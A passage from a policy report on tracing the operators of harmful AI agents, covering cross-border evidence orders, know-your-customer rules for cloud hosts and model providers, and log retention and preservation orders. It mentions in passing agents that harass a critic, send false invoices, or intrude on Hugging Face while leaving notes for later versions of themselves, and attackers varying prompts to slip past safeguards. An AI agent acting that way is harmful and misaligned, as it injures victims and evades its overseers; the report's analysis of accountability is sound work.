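Mutual assistance is slow partly because authorities in the provider's country review the request as a safeguard. In a 2021 discussion written up by the Brussels Privacy Hub, one speaker argued that a growing number of requests did not justify bypassing this review. He thought direct orders to providers would endanger the professional confidentiality of journalists, doctors and lawyers, as well as suspects' right to an effective remedy.

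The final Regulation addresses some of this. A prosecutor can use an order only if a similar one would be available in a domestic case. When an order seeks content, the provider's host state normally has 10 days to object, for example because the order would violate press freedom or another fundamental right. The authorities must tell the user about the order, though they can delay doing so, and the user can challenge it in court in the issuing state.

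*Cross-border access to electronic evidence in criminal matters* (Sachoulidou, 2024) describes an earlier, informal channel in which police asked foreign providers for data and the providers cooperated voluntarily. Defenders of formal orders can also argue that an order with a right of appeal is an improvement on that channel.

Safeguards are weakest for the records that identify an operator. A prosecutor can request a name and IP addresses for any crime without a judge's approval or notice to the host state. Defamation is a crime in several EU countries, so a prosecutor could use this power against an anonymous critic. The provider can object on press freedom grounds, but it has to rely on the certificate it receives. The certificate doesn't include the summary of the case, so the provider might not realise that the account belongs to a journalist.

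US law also generally bars American companies from giving content directly to foreign authorities without a CLOUD Act agreement. A company that receives a content order can object within 10 days, which suspends the order while a court in the issuing state weighs the two countries' interests. The American ban therefore still protects the operator's prompts from direct disclosure, and the prosecutor has to return to mutual assistance to seek them.

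Critics make a similar argument about CLOUD Act agreements. Balsillie Papers recommends that Canada suspend its negotiations until it establishes that an agreement would be constitutional. The Act's human rights conditions and its protection for Americans are meant to replace case-by-case review by US courts, but they have not prevented disputes. The 2026 Lawfare report says the United Kingdom used its agreement to support an order that Apple decrypt data, although the Act does not allow agreements to create decryption duties.

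European governments also object to American orders for data stored in Europe. In a memo dated 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act in talks with foreign governments by 19 December, according to EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), which draws on Reuters. France and the EU were considering protections against foreign legal demands. Depending on their wording, these protections could slow American investigators tracing an operator through a European host.

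## Identity checks on customers of computing power and models

An investigator who obtains an account's records may find only a false name the customer typed in. A know-your-customer (KYC) check makes this less likely, because the company has to establish who the customer is and keep a record of the evidence. US banks have had to run such checks since 2003, but US cloud hosts and model providers generally do not have to. The US government proposed requiring them for cloud hosts in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic now check some customers voluntarily.

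### The steps of a KYC check

Suppose Paul, the invented harasser, sets up a company called Northgate and asks a cloud host for an account in the company's name. A full identity check would have six steps.

1. Collect. The host asks for Northgate's name, address and contact details, and for Paul's.
2. Verify. It compares them with something Paul can't easily invent, such as the company register and his passport.
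3. Find the beneficial owner. It asks which people own or control Northgate, and verifies them too.
4. Screen. It compares the names with lists of people and companies it may not serve.
5. Record. It notes what it collected, how it checked each item and what it found.
6. Recheck. It repeats some of the work if Northgate changes hands or the account's activity no longer fits what Paul told it.

The procedure for checking customers' identities comes from banking. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the US Commerce Department, adapted it for cloud hosts in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

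| Step | US banks | 2024 proposal for cloud hosts | Use in tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses | Leads to other companies, even if the name is false |
| Verify | Documents or outside sources, until the bank reasonably believes it knows who the customer is | Much the same standard, but only for foreign customers and owners | A name that someone has checked |
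| Find the beneficial owner | For a company, anyone who owns at least 25%, plus one person who controls it | Anyone who owns at least 25% or has substantial control | A person behind a company |
| Screen | Sanctions lists | Any country or person the Commerce Department restricts | Little |
| Record | Identifying details, until five years after the account closes | A description of the evidence, the checks and the results, until two years after the account's last use or closure | Keeps the evidence available |
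| Recheck | When monitoring turns up a relevant change | New owners when they join, and the host's own procedures every year | Shows a change of control |

Verification and recording matter most for tracing. If the host never verified Paul's name, its file contains only what he chose to type. If it verified him but recorded only that he passed, an investigator cannot tell which document he used or whether it was genuine.

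Even if a provider only collects customer information, an investigator can follow the IP addresses and payment details. Screening customers against sanctions lists helps least, because very few people who harass a former colleague are on one.

### Executive Order 13984 and the 2024 proposal

In January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud hosts. The order was meant to address attackers who rented a server briefly, then moved to another before investigators could serve legal papers on the host. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record their identities. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on AI, added duties for those resellers. The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024 and took comments until the end of April.

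The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing resources on which customers can run software they choose. The bureau read this broadly to include free trials, virtual servers, whole machines and proxy services, which people often use to hide an IP address, but not domain name registration. A model provider's API probably falls outside the definition, because customers send text to the provider's model and can't run other software. The proposal would therefore have covered the server that runs Paul's agent, but probably not his model account.

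Hosts would have collected the same details from every customer but verified them only for foreign customers. If Paul is American, his host would have had to ask for his name but not check it. This limit came from the executive order, which deals with foreign attackers, and it makes the proposal much less useful for tracing agents in general.

A foreign operator could also pretend to be American. The host would have to judge that claim from the details he supplied, and the Bureau of Industry and Security asked commenters whether those details were enough to identify foreign customers. A Canadian bank card or IP address would give the host reason to doubt him, but he could avoid both by using a VPN and a prepaid card bought in the United States.

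Each host could design its own procedure for the customers it had to verify, based on its services and the risks they posed. It could use documents, other sources or both, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The bureau decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. The procedure had to specify when the host would refuse an account, monitor it more closely or close it if the host couldn't verify the customer. It also had to give honest customers a way to fix a failed check.

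### The 25 percent ownership test

When the customer was a company, the host would have had to identify every individual who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it, and verify the identities of any who were foreign. The control test matters because owners can easily stay under 25%. If five people each owned 20% of Northgate, none of them would meet the ownership test, and the host would have to find out who ran the company. The bureau asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

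Neither test is designed to identify the person who starts an agent. Suppose a Canadian marketing firm has two equal shareholders, and a junior employee directs an agent against a critic of the firm. The host would have verified both owners but might not know of the employee. An investigator would still be much better off, because the owners are real people who could probably work out which employee was responsible.

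### Resellers, records and exemptions

American resellers would have had the same duties as the hosts they bought from. Foreign resellers were outside the bureau's direct reach, so it proposed to regulate them through their American suppliers. Under the proposal, a host could do business only with foreign resellers that ran their own identity checks, and it had to give the bureau a copy of a reseller's procedures within ten days of a request. If evidence showed that a reseller was not following its procedures, the host would have had thirty days to end the relationship.

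The bureau did not count foreign subsidiaries of American hosts as American providers. A Canadian operator who rented from an American company's German subsidiary might therefore have avoided the identity check that the parent company would have had to run.

A host's record had to describe the evidence the customer supplied, how the host checked it, the results, and how the host resolved any serious discrepancy. The bureau chose a retention period of two years after an account's last use or closure so that law enforcement could get the records if the account later came under suspicion.

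Hosts could apply for an exemption for themselves, for a type of account or customer, or for a particular foreign reseller. To get one, they had to show that they followed security practices that deter abuse. Some commenters opposed any exemptions as contrary to the order's purpose. Their objection is stronger for tracing than for prevention. A host that is good at spotting attacks may stop many of them, but spotting an attack doesn't give it a verified name to pass on.

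### Where the proposal stands

American cloud hosts appear to have no general duty to verify their foreign customers' identities, because no final rule requiring it had been found by early December 2026. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* as proposed but not enacted.

The proposal also lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. That order had instructed the department to make foreign resellers check their customers, and it was the basis for the proposed requirement that hosts report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The revocation did not affect Executive Order 13984, so the department could still pursue the basic checks on foreign customers.

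### Egan and Heim's computing threshold

Egan and Heim had proposed a different kind of KYC scheme in October 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to know who was developing the most capable AI models, and to close loopholes in its controls on chip exports. Cloud hosts would identify customers who used very large amounts of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The threshold for computing power would change over time so that the scheme covered only the most advanced training runs.

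Later that month, the Biden administration set its own threshold in Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

An ordinary agent comes nowhere near that figure. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for each token it processes. Suppose Paul rents a machine and runs a model with 8 billion parameters on it. His agent sends forty replies a day, and each reply involves 5,000 tokens of instructions, history and new text:

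2 × 8,000,000,000 × 40 × 5,000 = 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a day

At that rate, the agent would take about 86 million years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A model a hundred times larger would still take more than 800,000 years.

The government could not solve this by lowering the threshold, because any threshold low enough to cover Paul would also cover almost everyone else who rents a server. Computing power is a reasonable guide to who is building an advanced model, but a poor one to harassment or fraud, because that harm depends on what the agent writes and to whom.

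### Customer checks in the 2026 export rules

Two export rules that the United States adopted in 2026 also require companies to check who uses their computing power. The rules are meant to keep advanced American chips from military users and other restricted customers, especially in China, not to find the operators of harmful agents.

The January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, and others of similar or lower performance, to China and Macau. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse a licence for such sales. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions, two of which involve customer checks.

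The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and submit it to the bureau. The procedures must prevent remote access by prohibited parties, such as military users, weapons programmes and companies on US restriction lists. The exporter must also list any intended customer that will rent the chips remotely and is located in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent company there.

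These conditions could give the US government a list of businesses that rent chips from a Chinese data centre. If one of those businesses resold computing time to thousands of customers, the list would not have to name the person running a particular agent. The data centre or the reseller might have a record of that person, but an American investigator would still have to get it from a company in China.

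The second rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the US government had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not in itself an export. A Chinese company that could not buy certain chips could therefore rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using such arrangements to get around existing restrictions.

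According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers providing computing power to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

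"Significant" means more than 12 million units on the US government's scale of chip performance. The H200-class chips in the January rule each rate below 21,000, so more than 570 are needed to exceed that threshold. Paul's agent needs at most one such chip, and none if he uses a hosted model.

To comply, a data centre must learn where a large customer and its parent company are headquartered. This is close to the beneficial-owner step of a KYC check, but it stops at the parent company and need not identify a person. The rule may still help tracing a little if it leads data centres to keep better ownership records for all their business customers.

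### Identity verification at OpenAI

Model providers have more direct evidence of an agent's behaviour than chip exporters, because they have its instructions and replies. OpenAI introduced identity checks for API customers in April 2025. Singh reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that organisations might need a government identity document to use some of OpenAI's advanced models.

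The system has since grown. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer may have to verify a person's identity, a business or both before using certain products, features, models or programmes. OpenAI does not list the models there. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* also describes a more general practice of occasionally asking users for a government document to confirm that they are eligible for its services.

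For OpenAI's identity check, a customer needs an original, unexpired government photo ID and may also need to take a selfie. OpenAI does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital IDs. A business gives its legal name, its registered or operating address and, if asked, an official number such as a tax identifier. OpenAI may compare these details with official registers and ask the applicant to show that the business has authorised them to complete the check.

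OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, which is particularly useful against repeat offenders. A banned user can normally create a new email address and open another account within minutes. To use a model that requires identity verification, however, the user also needs someone else's identity document and may need that person to pass a facial check.

But a customer who fails or declines the check keeps the access they already had. Paul's agent writes short, unpleasant replies to social media posts, which an ordinary model can do, so he could ignore the request for his passport and keep running the agent.

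### Identity verification at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes introducing similar checks for "a few use cases". Users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. An individual shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation does the same and also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

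A company called Persona collects and holds the images. Anthropic does not store them itself, but it can view the records through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long to keep it, so an investigator would probably start with Anthropic. Anthropic will share the data when it receives a valid legal demand.

The kind of legal demand affects how much of the file an investigator gets. Prosecutors can get the name with a subpoena, but they might need a court order for passport images or selfies, because the Stored Communications Act's list of basic subscriber records does not mention them. A private victim may not get those images at all, since the judge in *Kippes* refused a request for identity-check files. For both, the verified name is the most useful item and the easiest to get.

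### Checks for customers who want hacking functions

Both companies check identities more systematically when a customer wants help with computer security work. A request to find and exploit a flaw in a server could come from an attacker or the server's owner, and the text alone may not show which.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets verified security professionals work with fewer interruptions from safeguards that normally block security work. Since Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, the program has offered three levels of access, according to Anthropic. API and enterprise organisations can apply for any of them, but individuals, including independent researchers, can get only Defense Access. Applicants have to verify themselves and their organisation, describe their security work and confirm that they have suitable security controls.

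OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it calls an "identity and trust-based framework". For GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version of an earlier model, the company added stronger verification and controls on individual accounts, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI tunes GPT-5.5-Cyber for more permissive security workflows* reports.

| Check | When a customer meets it | Evidence | Whom it identifies |
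|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, identity | Before using certain products, features, models or programmes | Original photo document, and a selfie on request | One person, for one account or organisation |
| OpenAI, business | Before using certain products, features, models or programmes | Legal name, address, and official numbers or documents on request | The business, and sometimes the applicant's authority to act for it |
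| Anthropic, individual | When using certain capabilities, or during platform, safety or compliance checks | Physical photo document, perhaps a live selfie | The person who completes the check |
| Anthropic, organisation | The same occasions | The same items, plus legal name, address and registration number | The organisation and the person who completes the check |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | On applying for fewer blocks on security work | Details of the organisation and applicant, a description of the work, and confirmation of security controls | The organisation and the applicant, not necessarily each user |

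When an organisation applies to the cyber programme, the checks identify the organisation better than its individual users. Anthropic tells organisations to apply once, and their administrators then decide which staff get access. If a staff member misuses the model, Anthropic has a verified organisation to contact, and the organisation has to find the individual. This should work at a real security company that keeps track of its staff, but it would work badly if the applicant had set up the company to get access.

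In an earlier version of the programme, Anthropic also required members to switch on data retention. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic not to keep their API data had to create a separate workspace where it did. Identity checks and retained data are much more useful for tracing together than separately, because investigators can use the call logs to match the harm to an account and the verified name to identify the account holder.

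The programme also partly fills the gap that Anthropic's July policy on identity documents reportedly left for API customers. They must verify their identity to use the more permissive hacking functions, but those who want only ordinary text do not have to apply and may never have their identity checked.

### Laws that would require checks

As of early December 2026, no US federal law was known to require model providers to verify their customers. The 2024 proposal would probably not have covered these providers, and the export rules deal with chips.

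California came closer with Senate Bill 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect identifying information from customers who wanted enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. Like Egan and Heim's scheme, it would not have covered customers who used computing power only to run an agent.

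China already requires identity checks under rules on synthetic content that took effect in January 2023. Companies whose services generate text, images or video must verify their users' real identities before letting them publish information through the service. They can use a mobile phone number, an identity card number or a business registration code. A phone number is enough because Chinese phone companies have to identify the people who buy SIM cards. The check covers ordinary users as well as those who want unusual functions, so it would be more likely to catch someone like Paul. It also creates an identity record for almost everyone who publishes through such a service.

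### The case against mandatory checks

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which represents hosting and cloud companies, and the US Chamber of Commerce have argued that identity checks on cloud customers would be expensive and achieve little. The 21 comments the government received in 2021, before it drafted its proposal, contain similar arguments.

Most of those commenters expected substantial compliance costs. Cloud hosts collected no standard set of details at the time, although most asked for an email address and a means of payment. Anthony Rapa, a lawyer at Blank Rome, compared the proposal to the rules for banks but pointed out that banks are used to such work, while cloud hosts would have to build their systems from scratch.

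Small companies could bear much of the burden. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The lower figure covers the main cloud hosts, and the upper one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, nearly all of them small businesses. The bureau acknowledged that most resellers probably did not sell cloud services, so the true number should be well below the maximum. It also planned to let American resellers adopt their supplier's procedures, which would save them some work.

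Some commenters also doubted that the checks would work, because attackers are skilled enough to avoid them. They are partly right, since a determined attacker can forge a document, use a stolen or borrowed account, or choose a host in another country. In 2024 Joseph Cox, a journalist at 404 Media, passed the identity check at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, with an image of a fake document from the site OnlyFake. OpenAI and Anthropic make this harder by refusing photographs of images and asking some users for a selfie, but neither has published figures on how many forgeries still pass.

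Many operators are not determined attackers, so the objection is weaker than it seems. The company whose retention agent drifts into harassment would pass a check honestly. Paul might well give a model provider his real passport if he didn't expect anyone to connect the account with Dana's messages. An operator who does use a forged document has to spend time and money getting it, and may leave evidence with the forger.

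Commenters also warned that foreign customers might take their business to hosts outside the United States, although they were discussing the bureau's proposed power to restrict whole countries or particular foreign customers. If honest customers left because the identity check was inconvenient and attackers left to avoid it, American hosts would lose revenue and American investigators would lose records they can now subpoena.

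### Evidence from banking

No published study appears to measure whether identity checks at cloud hosts or model providers make it easier to identify wrongdoers. The 2024 proposal would have produced some relevant data by requiring each host to report every year how often it failed to verify a foreign customer and what it did in response. Banking has a longer record of identity checks, but the results only partly answer the question.

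The best experiment on identity checks tested firms that set up companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in over 180 countries, asking for companies that could not be traced to their owners. International standards required the firms to identify their clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any identity document. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

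Like these firms, resellers of cloud services and model access are often small and compete on convenience, and regulators seldom look at them. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect uneven compliance if the government required resellers to check identities, and to test them with undercover customers instead of relying on the written procedures they submit.

Research on money laundering is often even more discouraging. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Pol estimated that the system of controls affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs companies more than a hundred times what governments recover from criminals. But money recovered is the wrong measure of how well the controls help police trace offenders. A bank's identity file may lead police to a fraudster who has already spent everything he stole, and Pol's calculation would count that as no recovery.

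For its 2020 report *Anti-Money Laundering*, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. It estimated that between 2015 and 2018, 72% had used in investigations the reports that banks file on suspicious customers and large cash transactions. The office also examined eleven banks, where all anti-money-laundering work cost about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest.

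The survey shows that investigators find bank reports useful. It doesn't isolate the effect of identity checks, since the reports also describe transactions, or show how many suspects police would have found without the reports. The cost figures support the commenters' worry about small companies, but they are hard to apply to cloud hosts. A bank watches every payment for signs of crime, while a cloud host under the 2024 proposal would mainly have had to verify new customers and keep the results.

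### Checks scaled to risk

Many of these drawbacks grow with the number of customers a company checks. Suppose a model provider has a million API customers, and its check wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants. Checking everyone would turn away about 20,000 honest customers. If only 30,000 customers want advanced hacking functions, checking just those customers would turn away about 600. It would also create far fewer identity files that could be stolen.

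Several of the 2021 commenters asked for this kind of flexibility, and the bureau's proposal allowed each host to match its checks to the risks of its services. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly concentrate their checks on particular models and functions. This approach makes sense for hacking, because the most dangerous requests depend on capabilities that a provider can reserve for verified customers. Such a check could obstruct a customer like the suspected Chinese state group that used Claude Code for espionage, though a state group is also well placed to supply false documents.

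Scaling identity checks by capability does much less to address harassment, fraud and defamation. Paul's agent, MJ Rathbun and the agent that emailed false invoices to the bakery needed only ordinary writing and research. A provider that scales its checks this way will class all three as low-risk, even though they cause the kind of harm that leaves a victim looking for an unknown operator.

A provider could also scale its checks to customers' behaviour. It might ask for identification when an account's instructions name a private individual or when an agent starts sending large numbers of unsolicited messages. This would reach more operators like Paul, but the provider would have to examine what customers are doing, which raises its own privacy objections. The checks would also interrupt many legitimate users, such as journalists and debt collectors, who routinely write about named people.

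Timing limits this kind of check too. If the provider asks Paul for his passport only after Dana complains, he will probably abandon the account. That might stop the messages for a while, but the provider would have no better evidence of his identity than when he signed up.

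## How long records are kept, and at what cost

A verified name helps an investigator only if a record still links it to the harm. Model providers usually delete ordinary API prompts within a month or two, while banks keep a cardholder's identity details for years. Investigators who start late may therefore learn who held an account but not how it was used.

### Prompts and replies

By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is reasonably necessary to protect its services or a third party from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30-day default for API customers. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a conversation as breaking its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven. Google keeps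 Gemini API records for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* page.

Many businesses use the same models through a cloud company, where different rules apply. Google may log prompts to its ordinary models on its cloud service if its software detects suspicious activity, but customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. Google generally logs every prompt and reply for the most capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

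Providers keep consumer chats longer because users want to return to them. OpenAI and Anthropic remove a chat from their systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

| Service | Ordinary prompts and replies | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law or safety requires it |
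| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period |
| Google Cloud, ordinary Google models | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, most capable Anthropic and OpenAI models | Up to 30 days | No separate period |
| ChatGPT and Claude consumer accounts | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years at Anthropic |

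A retention period of "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so an investigator may not find a record of a call from three weeks ago. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not retain conversation content by default except for its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. It keeps content from those models for at least 30 days.

Suarez and Mieczkowski advise lawyers to assume that a chat their client deleted still exists. That is sensible for someone protecting a client, but an investigator should assume that deleted chats are gone and act quickly to obtain the records that remain.

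Some services for building agents keep far more than a log of calls. Anthropic keeps session transcripts from its hosted agent service until the operator deletes them, and OpenAI does the same with the stored state of its hosted agents. Paul, the invented harasser, runs his own harness, so his provider would have only the short-lived log. Anthropic also offers organisations a compliance system that stores, for six years by default, transcripts of Claude Code sessions run on staff machines, which could help a company work out which employee started a harmful agent.

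### Account, network and payment records

Companies seldom publish a fixed retention period for account data. Anthropic keeps consumers' personal data for as long as "reasonably necessary" for its purposes. In practice, a company needs a customer's name and email address while the account is open, and invoices for tax and accounting for some years afterwards.

Retention periods for network logs vary more. Amazon's cloud business shows customers the last 90 days of administrative events on their accounts by default. GitHub shows an organisation's owners 180 days of account activity, but only seven days of events where someone copied or uploaded code. Both companies may hold more records than they show customers. No general US law requires internet providers to record which household had which IP address, so each provider chooses how long to keep those records, often several months.

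Payment records are kept the longest, and EU law has a five-year retention rule much like the one for US banks. If Dana, Paul's victim, took a year to reach Paul's bank, the bank would still have Paul's name.

An investigator who reaches the model provider late in a trace will probably find no records left there. Tracing an agent from one company to the next takes time at every step, so success often depends on the record kept for the shortest time. Investigators should therefore ask every company they can identify to preserve its records before they start working through the companies in order.

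### Contracts under which prompts are not stored

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the provider processes a prompt, returns the reply and stores neither. Banks, hospitals and law firms want these agreements because they hold other people's confidential information. OpenAI and Anthropic have to approve the customer first. Paul would be unlikely to get such an agreement himself, but he might use an app whose maker has one.

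Providers keep a good deal of data even under these agreements. OpenAI distinguishes a customer's content from "system data", which includes account information, billing details and usage statistics. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which score text for signs of misuse, and may keep the text of a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. The agreements also don't cover features that need storage, such as uploaded files.

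An investigator with an API key could still identify the account holder, but one with only the text of a message usually could not, because the provider would have nothing to compare it with. A canary could work only if the provider knew about it in advance and looked for it while processing each call, so Chocron and colleagues' protocol would have to change.

Zero retention also makes it harder for providers to notice abuse, and in June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for its most capable models. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards, and each would look harmless alone.

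Customers in regulated industries objected. In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero retention, and previewed a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. Anthropic announced a similar plan in September, developed with more than 100 customers. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Claude Fable with zero retention after all.

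Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement in which a customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. The customer pays the cloud company for the storage. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI learns only a problem's category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more.

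The Stack reports that Anthropic's customers can store the data under their own retention policies. This should work well when a bank's agent goes wrong, because the bank is easy to find and has strong reasons to investigate. But if the customer were the wrongdoer, it would hold the best evidence of its own wrongdoing, and the arrangement would work badly. Much therefore depends on how carefully providers choose which customers are eligible.

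### What a longer period would save

A simple calculation shows how much evidence is lost when providers keep records only briefly. The figures are illustrative, because nobody appears to have published data on how long victims take to discover that an agent has harmed them.

Suppose the delay between a model call and the discovery of the harm follows an exponential distribution. This means that a harm nobody has noticed yet is equally likely to come to light on any given day, however much time has passed. If the mean delay is m days and the provider keeps its log for T days, the chance that the record still exists on discovery is:

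1 − e^(−T/m)

With a mean delay of 45 days before a record is needed, a 30-day retention period preserves it in about 49% of cases and a 180-day period in about 98%. The longer period requires the provider to store six times as much data at any moment.

| Retention period | Mean delay of 10 days | Mean delay of 45 days | Mean delay of 120 days | Stored volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 95% | 49% | 22% | 1 |
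| 55 days | Over 99% | 71% | 37% | 1.8 |
| 90 days | Over 99% | 86% | 53% | 3 |
| 180 days | Over 99% | 98% | 78% | 6 |

The assumed delay matters as much as the retention period. Dana notices an insult the same day, so 30 days may be enough for harassment. A business that pays a false invoice might not notice until its accountant reviews the quarter. If the delay averages 45 days, extending retention from 30 days to 60 preserves the records in another 25% of cases, while extending it from 150 to 180 adds less than 2% for the same extra storage.

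If victims and police need another 14 days after discovery to get a request to the right provider, the record will still exist in only 30% of cases under the 30-day period, but in 97.5% under the 180-day period. Real investigations can take much longer. When Homeland Security sought a man's ChatGPT records in 2025, the warrant came about five months after he had entered the Sherlock Holmes prompt. An API log would normally have expired in May, four months before the warrant.

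Storing text is cheap. A provider that handles 10 trillion tokens a day, at roughly four bytes each, would accumulate 1,200 terabytes of logs in 30 days and 7,200 in 180. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 30 days of logs would cost $24,000 a month and keeping 180 days would cost $144,000, a small expense for a large provider. Backups and indexes would multiply that, and images take far more room than text. The larger drawbacks of keeping logs are the engineering expense, the loss of customers, and the harm that a breach or a sweeping legal demand could do to people whose prompts are in them.

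### Preservation requests and litigation holds

Under § 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, US investigators can require a provider to preserve existing records that might otherwise expire before a warrant is ready. They can make the request by letter or email, without a judge's approval. The provider must keep the records for 90 days, and for another 90 if the investigators renew the request.

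In the false-invoice case, the FBI could send these letters to the email service and the cloud host as soon as it identified them. The host would copy the server's disk, so the operator could no longer destroy that evidence by deleting the server. But § 2703(f) does not require a provider to record anything new. Model providers would also be free to ignore the letter if a court decided that the Act did not cover them, although most would probably comply.

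The ease of these requests has drawn criticism. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that when a provider copies a customer's messages at the government's request, the copying is a seizure that the government must justify under the Fourth Amendment. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in *United States v. Rosenow* (2022) because the copying had not stopped the user from controlling his account.

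Private victims can't use § 2703(f), so in civil cases they rely mainly on the litigation hold, a party's duty to stop routinely deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. Under Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), a court can act if a party lost electronic evidence because it didn't take reasonable steps to keep it. The harshest measures, such as telling the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable to that party, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

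That duty would bind Paul but generally not his model provider, because Dana isn't suing the provider. She can still ask the provider to keep its logs. OpenAI's policy lets the company keep logs longer when reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm, which arguably describes Dana. If the provider refuses, she needs a subpoena or a court order. Patrick Kippes, the fraud victim who sued 25 John Does, waited fifteen weeks for the court's permission to subpoena. Dana's lawyer should therefore ask the judge for an immediate preservation order and argue about disclosure later.

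When the company itself is under investigation, a single formal notice can cover all the relevant records. In August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the Hugging Face intrusion, including any notes its agent had left for later versions of itself (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

### The *New York Times* preservation order

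The broadest known order to preserve AI logs came from a copyright case. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging among other things that ChatGPT gave users copies of *Times* articles. Other news organisations brought similar suits. The logs could show how often ChatGPT reproduced articles, but OpenAI was still deleting chats at users' request and API logs after 30 days.

In January 2025, the news organisations asked for an order requiring OpenAI to keep everything. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI had still not answered her when the news organisations renewed their request in May. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might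 require it.

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't affect customers with such an agreement, because OpenAI had no stored text from them to preserve. It also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for universities.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the tens of billions of conversations it already kept were enough for a representative sample. Wang rejected this in the *Order* (2025) of 16 May, using the example of a hypothetical user who had bypassed the newspaper's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and deleted his chats. If such users were more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the remaining conversations would understate the copying.

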